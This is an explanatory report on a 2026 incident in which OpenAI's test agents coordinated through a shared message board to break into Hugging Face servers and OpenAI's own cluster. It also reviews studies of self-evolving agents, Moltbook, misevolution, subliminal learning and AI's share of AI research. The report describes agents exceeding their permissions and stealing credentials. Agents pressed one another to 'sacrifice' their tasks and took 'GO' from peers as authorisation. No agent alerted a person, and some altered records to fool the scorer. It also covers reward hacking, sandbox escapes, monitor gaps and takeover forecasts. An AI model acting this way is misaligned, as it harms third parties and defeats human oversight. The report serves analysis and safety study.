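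By the afternoon, agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they eventually did so on 41 of them, according to OpenAI. They also took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack, most of the agents taking part stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later.

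Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. That same day, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of Artifactory. A security alert led OpenAI to stop the test. By the next day, the company had connected the activity to the Hugging Face breach.

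OpenAI had several earlier chances to discover what was happening:

| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The information did not lead to an effective response |
| 27 June | An alert led security staff to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
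| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test within six hours |

The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse, because staff who investigated it learned that agents were communicating. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the message board or its significance. The company had plenty of warnings, but they did not reach people who understood them and could stop the test.

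### How the agents changed one another

Agents influenced one another mainly through the messages and files on the board, which held more than 70,000 of them by the end of 13 July. Of those that Wijk and colleagues could classify, about half shared information or ideas, a quarter were questions or requests, and only about 5 per cent were explicit coordination, such as assignments and vetoes.

Agents also picked up ways of working from one another. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent came up with the same idea, apparently independently, and others took it up. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

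The agent that started the board had too little budget to continue for long. When another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first sent it a file of notes, and the second took over the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other coordinators led the Hugging Face attack.

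Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of any agent that tried them. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers for these, often agents that had little budget left or had already seen their flag. The agents called any agent that had seen its flag "poisoned", because they assumed the scorer would fail it anyway.

One such agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to delay it. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save "hundreds" of others. After reasoning it through, the reluctant agent agreed. A different agent still had a very large budget left but agreed after similar appeals, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Both agents that agreed had more to lose than they thought, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the flag.

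A message from one agent could therefore lead another to give up the goal OpenAI had set. Not every agent went along with this. Shortly before submitting its own work, the agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment decided the risk was too great and withdrew.

Agents also accepted permission from other agents that had no authority to give it. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its instructions did not allow it to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. In a separate case, an agent said it would take a risky step unless another agent vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto.

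On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature can prove which agent gave an order, but not whether that agent had the authority to give it. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

### Agents that refused

Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents often recognised that it was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

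Some agents did refuse. One recognised that another agent was uploading malicious datasets and decided to keep away. OpenAI quotes another as calling the attack "clearly unethical" and writing, "We won't." A few also acted to stop the transfer of private data.

Other agents ruled out some actions but kept attacking. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, yet continued to use stolen credentials. Another proposed to the group that it email a dataset's owner to ask for access. An agent vetoed this as social engineering, or manipulating people to get around security, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The vetoing agent was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

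No agent alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all the records they had and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some decided that reporting was not part of their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone, but did not try to find a way. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

Agents might report more often if they had an obvious way to do so, but this incident cannot show whether they would. It does show that even a large group may not include one agent that raises the alarm. Most of these 1,200 agents were copies of one model, so they were far from independent observers.

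### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI searched the records of its tests and earlier training runs for the origins of this behaviour. It found four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

Training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original anyway, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack.

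OpenAI had also trained that model to be highly persistent and let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. The more reasoning effort an agent used, the more likely it was to join the message board. Persistence is valuable when a solution exists, as one did for Navier-Stokes, but an agent with an impossible task may run out of permitted things to try and turn to forbidden ones.

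The unauthorised communication may have grown out of legitimate teamwork. OpenAI trains some models to share work through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to situations where they did not have it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data with one another, rose sharply.

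Once agents could communicate, they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. Some abandoned their own tasks and gained access or collected credentials for the group. Wijk and colleagues report that one researcher suggested training in teamwork may have led agents to treat these goals as instructions.

These explanations are plausible, but reviewing records cannot show how much each cause contributed. OpenAI could learn more by repeating the test in a properly sealed environment and removing one suspected cause at a time. For example, if agents still tried to break out when every task was solvable, impossible tasks would be a less important cause than they now seem.

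OpenAI also faults itself for leaving safeguards off. It had deliberately disabled the filters that block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities. But the agents also lacked both the instructions that OpenAI gives its public products and the "auto-review" model that checks risky actions, and nothing monitored their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

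The purpose of the test justifies disabling the filters, but not omitting the monitor. A monitor that only reads and raises an alarm would not have lowered the agents' scores. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

After the incident, OpenAI tested the safeguards that had been missing. It found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. The auto-review model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested. The company estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

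These results are encouraging but preliminary, and they come from the company whose safeguards are in question. OpenAI also acknowledges that it used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. A monitor will usually do better when its developers already know what to look for.

Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a company runs thousands of agents. If 2 per cent of 20,000 agents would break into infrastructure, a 100-fold reduction would cut their number from 400 to four. The main message board began with a request from a single agent, although agents under the usual safeguards might also have been less likely to answer it.

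People also have to act on an alert, which they did not do on 27 June. OpenAI has since required staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company wants shutdown to eventually be automatic in serious cases.

### The limits of the independent review

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they examined dated from 7 July or later. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, the later break-in to its own cluster and the training that produced the agents. The review therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but provides little evidence on whether the company is right about how training caused it.

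On the second visit, the investigators had records for about 285 agents, which covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. By the end they had records for about 1,300 agents and could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

The investigators could not read all the records themselves because many ran to millions of tokens. They gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages, including errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents whose records they were reading. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack comes from this model's classifications.

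The investigators found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they could not rule it out. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". Agents in the incident had also altered parts of about 7 per cent of the records, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the automated scorer.

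The review's independence also had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information and restricted how many passages of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote, although the investigators say they noted any important removals. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly because they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers.

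### A warning of loss of control, or a badly run test?

OpenAI's summary of the incident calls it a "warning shot", evidence that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. Its technical report instead calls it an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The first description suggests companies may need to change how they develop AI, while the second suggests better tests might be enough.

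Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, gave a much stronger warning. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. "More than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and her six-month forecast covers only the ability to keep a hidden group running.

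The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found very little reasoning about how to hide from people, which counts against the more alarming reading. Their messages were stored in a service that OpenAI ran. Hugging Face locked them out, and OpenAI shut down the rest once it understood what was happening. The incident therefore does not meet the stricter definition of loss of control.

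But the agents' work could outlast them without a plan for survival. The first coordinator passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. Later agents rediscovered the message board and adopted its system of signatures, and on 19 July agents running another model used what earlier ones had left behind. This somewhat supports Cotra's concern that a group could persist even though each agent runs for only a few days.

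There is also a good case that OpenAI simply ran the test badly. It set impossible tasks, gave supposedly isolated agents a shared service, left the monitor off and failed to act on several warnings. People could have changed all of this. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, even suspected the company of seeking publicity. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he describes its July statement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The independent review has since confirmed the main events, so his criticism now applies mostly to how OpenAI presented them.

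If bad test design were the whole explanation, repairing the tests should have solved the problem. Yet further incidents came to light that autumn:

- Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported on 7 September that OpenAI's agents had taken over an online forum and that the company had waited weeks to disclose it.
- Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported on 26 September that agents had escaped from a secure sandbox the previous weekend, despite the improvements OpenAI had made since July. Fortune, which published Kahn's article, had reported a day earlier that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.
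- Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported in October that the further cases involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but had not discovered or disclosed them until months afterwards.

Some of these incidents may have happened before OpenAI strengthened its security, so they do not all show that the repairs failed, but they make it hard to regard the Hugging Face attack as an outlier. The September escape is the most informative because it happened after the repairs and tested them directly.

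OpenAI's monitoring detected that escape within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). This was much faster than in July, when the main message board operated for more than ten days before an alert exposed it. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

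## Does safe behaviour last when agents learn from one another?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that no society of AI agents can combine these properties:

- continuous self-evolution, where the agents keep learning from their own interactions
- complete isolation, where nothing from outside corrects them
- safety invariance, where they stay as well aligned with human values as they were at the start

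If the self-evolution trilemma is correct, any group of agents that improves itself unattended will become less safe, however carefully its developers trained the first generation. The claim appeared in February 2026, some months before OpenAI's agents drew one another into the attack on Hugging Face. It rests on a mathematical argument, so readers can see exactly what it assumes.

### The derivation

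Wang and colleagues treat an agent as a probability distribution over all the texts it could produce. The safety standard, π\*, is another such distribution: the one that people would want. Nearly all of its weight lies on a set of safe outputs. If P_t is the distribution of the agents' outputs in round t, the distance from the standard is:

D(π\* ‖ P_t) = Σ π\*(z) log [π\*(z) / P_t(z)]

The sum runs over every possible text z. The distance is zero when the two distributions are the same, and large when the agents rarely produce something the standard calls for, such as a refusal to help with a crime.

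Each round of learning works as follows:

1. The system pools the agents' outputs, possibly after the agents have filtered them.
2. It draws N outputs from the pool at random.
3. Training adjusts every agent's weights to make those N outputs as likely as possible.

This is mutual updating through training data. Let Θ_t stand for the weights of all the agents in round t. The system is isolated if:

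P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, π\*) = P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t)

In words, someone who knows the agents' present weights could not predict the next weights any better by also knowing what people consider safe. Whatever the agents have absorbed about human standards was already in their starting weights. The history of the system then forms a Markov chain, in which each item depends on the past only through the item just before it (D_1 is the first round's sample of outputs, and so on):

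π\* → Θ_0 → D_1 → Θ_1 → D_2 → Θ_2 → …

A theorem called the data processing inequality applies to every such chain. It states that later items cannot contain more information about the source than earlier ones do:

I(π\*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π\*; Θ_t)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the safety standard by examining the agents. Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy may lose detail but cannot recover any that the first copy lost.

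Agents might lose information when a rare behaviour is missing from the data they train on. A behaviour with probability p is missing from N independent samples with probability (1 − p)^N. Suppose the ferry company's agents retrain every week on 10,000 of their own conversations. In one conversation out of 10,000, on average, a caller asks for another passenger's address and the agent refuses. The chance that a week's sample contains no such refusal is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. If the agents trained on 100,000 conversations a week, the refusal would be missing only about once in 22,000 weeks.

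When the refusal is missing, nothing in that week's training directly maintains it. Wang and colleagues argue that it will therefore tend to become less likely, and that the distance from the standard will grow. The distance can grow because the agents produce more unsafe outputs or because they keep only a narrow range of the safe ones.

### What the mathematics does not prove

The inequality uses "less than or equal to", so the information could stay the same forever. For example, a group of agents that kept a copy of its original weights would lose nothing. The inequality also doesn't specify how fast information is lost, so the loss could take a week or a thousand years.

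Agents could have a full description of what people consider safe and still act against it. Their behaviour could also move closer to that standard without any new information from outside, if they learned to apply a rule more consistently.

A behaviour that is missing from one week's sample is not necessarily lost either. It would be lost in the simplest model, where the agents' chance of refusing next week equals the frequency of refusals in this week's sample. In that model, the average chance stays the same from week to week, but once refusals disappear from a sample, they never return. The probability that they have disappeared is 37 per cent after one week, 53 per cent after two and about 84 per cent after ten. If agents worked like this, Wang and colleagues would be right to worry about rare behaviours.

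But AI models generalise. The weights that lead an agent to withhold an address also lead it to withhold a phone number or a cabin number, so examples of those refusals help preserve the habit of withholding addresses. If nobody asks for an address during a week, that week also provides no examples of an agent giving one out.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that if neither a behaviour nor anything similar appears in the sample, the behaviour's expected probability falls by a fixed proportion, apart from a small error term. The decline comes from this assumption, not from the inequality. Their theorem also assumes that the agents already produce some safe behaviour far less often than the standard requires, so it describes how a gap widens but doesn't prove that one must form. They formally conclude that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards less safety, which is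 a reasonable warning but much weaker than a proof of impossibility.

The result also applies only to isolated agents. If a person reads some of the ferry company's conversations each week and corrects the bad ones, those corrections bring in information about the standard, and the chain above no longer describes the system. The argument therefore does not apply to agents whose supervision concerns safety. A company could run its agents' code every night against a set of tests that cannot be altered, but if the tests measured only whether the code worked, the agents would still be isolated in the relevant sense.

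### Two closed systems

Wang and colleagues also tested two systems of agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one, an agent wrote questions and another learned to answer them through reinforcement learning. The results were then used to train the question writer. In the other, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in memory. Each system ran for 20 rounds without outside correction.

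After each round, the researchers used a known attack method to try to get the agents to comply with 50 harmful requests. They also tested truthfulness with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the reinforcement-learning system, the attack succeeded more and more often, and the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The memory system lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply.

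These results agree with the prediction, but they do not test the derivation closely. The derivation is about agents that imitate a random sample of their own outputs, whereas one of these systems learned from rewards and the other from notes. The model was also easy to attack from the start, as the first score of 3.6 indicates. Most importantly, the experiment had no matching system with an outside check, so it cannot show that isolation caused the decline. Agents might have become less safe under supervision too, if the supervisors looked only at how well the agents answered questions.

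### Was Moltbook a society of agents?

The rest of the paper's evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents only, which opened on 28 January 2026. It soon had 2.45 million registered agents and more than 12 million comments, according to *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026). Wang and colleagues describe several alarming exchanges. Agents founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote scriptures for it. They praised a post urging AIs to break free of human control, and some added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. Others took up a compressed symbolic language that people would find hard to read.

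People influenced Moltbook throughout, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed system. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners wrote files setting out each agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million of the agents, and that a security flaw let people post directly under any agent's name.

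Li tried to estimate how much of the activity was autonomous. Moltbook agents normally woke on a schedule, for example every four hours, so regular posting suggests an agent was acting on its own, and irregular posting that a person was prompting it. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent with an average gap of four hours and a standard deviation of one hour would score 0.25.

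| Score | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a person | 54.8% |

The method is rough. Li checked it against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Most accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular posting patterns, which Li takes as a sign that people had returned first. Yet Li also says a later surge of regular posting occurred because scheduled agents needed no manual help to resume, and the two explanations cannot both be right. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* describes most of the agents as autonomous, but even an agent that posts exactly every four hours may be acting out a personality that its owner wrote.

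The most striking cases look especially doubtful. The first post about Crustafarianism came from an account with irregular timing, and it advertised 63 remaining places for prophets, which sounds like a person's joke. The call to break free of human control came from an account named WinWard. Li found that WinWard and three other accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments on the site in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on one day. Li attributes all four accounts to one human operator. The agents that praised WinWard's post may still have shown poor judgement, but the episode did not start with agents drifting from human values on their own.

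It is also unclear that agents on Moltbook learned much from one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, measured how the content of agents' posts changed over time. They found that agents hardly responded to votes on their posts or to the agents they had exchanged comments with. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents had no shared memory of what had happened on the site. Moltbook is weak evidence on whether mutual learning makes agents unsafe, because so little of it seems to have taken place there.

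### How harmless experience makes agents less cautious

The evidence from controlled experiments is clearer. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn through memory. Agents based on seven models carried out ordinary, harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated home and saved notes on what had worked, while the models' weights stayed fixed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, added the most relevant notes to their instructions, and measured how often they complied. The table shows the results for four of the models with notes from a fixed set of past tasks.

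| Model | Harmful web tasks, without notes | With notes | Harmful household tasks, without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 77.0% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The web test had only 100 tasks, so Claude's increase amounts to six tasks and, taken alone, could be chance. But the rate rose for all seven models on all three safety tests that Zhao and colleagues used. In a second experiment, where agents kept adding notes as they worked, the rate rose early and never returned to its original level.

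Long instructions can make a model less reliable, so the researchers checked whether length alone explained the rise in harmful compliance. They replaced the notes with enough extra detail to keep the instructions the same length. GPT-4o then complied with 38 per cent of the harmful web tasks, compared with 37 per cent originally and 51 per cent with the notes it had gathered as it worked. The rise was evidently due to the content of the notes.

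Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lessons agents learn from ordinary work. Notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done, and almost never when to stop. A note on how to light a stove helps an agent make dinner, but it also helps an agent told to start a fire. Giving the agent more notes at a time made it less safe, even though each note was harmless.

Some of the increase came from greater competence rather than a loss of caution. The researchers asked people to identify the main cause in cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude in the simulated home, the main cause in 39 per cent of these cases was that the notes had corrected the format of its output. Its earlier "safe" results were partly due to failing to do the task properly. An agent that gets better at every task will also get better at harmful ones, unless it also becomes more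 willing to refuse them.

The rate of unsafe behaviour rose much less when the agents' memory included notes on 50 harmful tasks they had refused. But these agents also began to refuse harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks. When the notes instead described harmful tasks that an agent had carried out, safety deteriorated further.

Each agent in this study learned only from its own experience. A shared memory would give the same kind of note to agents that had never done the original task, so the effect would probably spread, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that. Deleting the notes should bring back most of the original caution because the weights had not changed, as the result with padded instructions suggests.

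### Memory, scaffold and weights compared

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several channels in separate experiments. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's self-improvement leads to unintended harm. The table shows four of their results and the effect of a simple remedy.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
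| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of customers' reactions | Cases where agents acted against the interests of users or owners | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow, part of the scaffold | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights | Safe answers to harmful requests | Above 62.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% |

The remedy for both kinds of memory was an instruction to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently. For the workflow, it was an instruction to consider safety when choosing between answers, and for the weights, it was extra safety training afterwards. Every remedy helped, but none restored the original level of safety.

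The experiment on customers' reactions shows how an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a sensible record. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past cases, giving the agent's action and the feedback it received in each case. With these in memory, leading models often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even where it was plainly wrong. One told a person who had been shot to try deep breathing. The researchers chose the memories, so the 71.8 per cent figure shows how easily such records mislead a model, not how often agents would write them.

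In a longer simulation, an agent produced a misleading record itself. It handled customer service safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and saved the experience. By round 60 its behaviour had suddenly become much less safe, because it had connected refunds with good ratings. If the ferry company's agents shared a memory, one such refund could change how all of them treated claims by the next morning. An engineer who checked them once a month would notice only after the refunds had been paid.

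The workflow result involved a change that looks innocent. After 20 rounds of optimisation for coding scores, the system made three attempts at each task and selected the best. The selection step favoured detailed, complete answers, so for a harmful request it could pick a working program over a harmless imitation. The Darwin Gödel Machine arrived at a similar step, and its coding benchmark would not have revealed such an effect.

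The experiment on weights comes closest to the closed loop that Wang and colleagues describe. Shao and colleagues tested models that had set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. The models became less safe even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. In the two models tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually rather than collapsing suddenly, as it had with memory. These results support the trilemma's prediction that safety declines, but the extra training partly reversed the decline, which shows that outside correction can undo some of the damage.

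Agents can also pick up faults when they reuse code from people or other agents. Shao and colleagues hid malicious instructions in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools for themselves. The most careful of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. Adding a one-sentence instruction to check each project for safety raised its refusal rate to 69 per cent, but nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through.

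### Subliminal learning

In the experiments on memory, a person could at least read the notes and guess what they might do. In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which tests the training-data channel:

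1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as pandas.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains something other than numbers.
4. The researchers train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a student trained on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction.

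Students often picked up the teacher's preference. The original study found that misalignment could pass from teacher to student this way too, through computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

van der Weijden and colleagues also tried other traits. One student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control student. A simple classifier could hardly tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would have picked the right one 53 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

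However, the effect varies greatly. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. Sequences of chess moves carried preferences less strongly than numbers did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. Finding out what protects Ministral 8B would be useful.

Subliminal learning also seemed for a time to depend on a shortcut in training. Researchers often train a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA, instead of the model's own weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers removed them. The untrained model named it 9 per cent of the time. These results made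 subliminal learning look too fragile to matter much in practice.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this account in November. Using 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, they trained one student with the smallest possible adapter and another by adjusting all its weights. The first student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, and the second only 3 per cent. But with 500,000 sequences, the preference passed strongly to both kinds of student. Repeating a small set of examples many times did not have the same effect. Training all the weights is therefore a weak safeguard for a company that trains on very large amounts of AI-written data.

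The same study tested several standard methods for keeping a student close to its original weights. They made the transfer stronger, even though a student that changes less would seem likely to pick up fewer side effects. Feng and colleagues suspect that adopting a simple preference is an easy way to fit the teacher's data, so a student that can change only a little is more likely to do so.

Most of these experiments use traits far simpler than honesty or respect for human control. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) found that students may absorb only the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it. Students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of their answers when their teacher hated cats, and in 42 per cent when it loved them. With the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference. Nobody can yet predict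 how faithfully a complicated disposition would pass from one model to another.

Transfer usually requires the student to share the teacher's base model. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different models, but it was weak. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by using a teacher from another family. This would be inconvenient for a company whose agents are all copies of one model and produce the training data for its next version.

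Another remedy is to filter the training data. Only a few numbers in each sequence carry the trait, namely those where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Amjith and colleagues report that leaving these out removes most of the effect. But finding them requires comparing teachers with different traits, which is hard if nobody knows what trait to look for.

Subliminal learning also exposes a gap in the remedies that Wang and colleagues propose for their trilemma. They suggest that people or fixed rules filter the agents' outputs before the next round of training. They also suggest returning the agents to an earlier version when they drift too far, adding fresh data from outside, and deleting old memories. They tested none of these. A filter would catch openly dangerous material, but it would let through a list of numbers or a note on how to light a stove.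 Returning to an earlier version does not depend on recognising bad data, but someone still has to notice that the agents have changed.

Developers therefore have to examine the trained agent as well as the data. Amjith and colleagues' method, which translates the changes in a student's weights into words, can help find traits that nobody thought to test for. It identified the hidden trait of nearly every student without access to the training data. However, those traits involved subjects such as cats and the colour purple, which a single word can identify. A tendency to deceive people might not produce such an obvious word.

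## How much of the work of building new models do AI agents now do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from below 1 per cent in February. Agents at the leading AI companies now write code for training new models, run experiments, monitor training runs and review one another's work. This is the deepest form of mutual updating, and a fault or an improvement that agents build into a successor can also affect that successor's work on the next model.

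According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), fully autonomous recursive self-improvement had not arrived and might never arrive, but it could come before most institutions are ready. Such self-improvement would go further than the Darwin Gödel Machine because the agents would also produce new model weights. There are several measures of how close companies are to this, but the most striking ones are the weakest evidence.

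### Why lines of code are not research progress

Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic put the share above 80 per cent in May 2026, and in a securities filing in October it reported more than 90 per cent for September. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. If both figures count the same thing, output rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and no estimate of AI progress shows a similar jump.

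Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa suggests some reasons. AI may use more than twice as many lines of code as a person to do the same thing. Researchers may also ask for code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which might be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code. These are Kwa's guesses, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

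In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic saved four years of work only if it would otherwise have paid someone to do it.

Even good code speeds up only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half deciding what to test and interpreting results. If *f* is the share of the work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

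overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If half of a researcher's work is coding (f = 0.5), coding eight times as fast makes the researcher about 1.8 times as fast overall. Coding 45 times as fast raises this only to just under 2, which is the limit however fast coding becomes. Anthropic has already met such a limit, because its engineers could not review code as fast as agents wrote it.

### What share of research do agents do?

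The 26 per cent estimate is more informative because it covers research as well as coding. Anthropic published it in September with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records and internal messages.
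2. It sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow.
3. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model rated the tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while people only supervise. By this measure, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

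The six-month rise from under 1 per cent may exaggerate how much Claude improved. A task counts towards the total only when Claude leads it rather than collaborates, so a modest gain in ability could add many tasks at once. Claude also rated its own contribution, and nobody outside the company has published a check of those ratings.

OpenAI instead estimates how often agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates for work without human help:

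| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | not given | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | not given | 25% |

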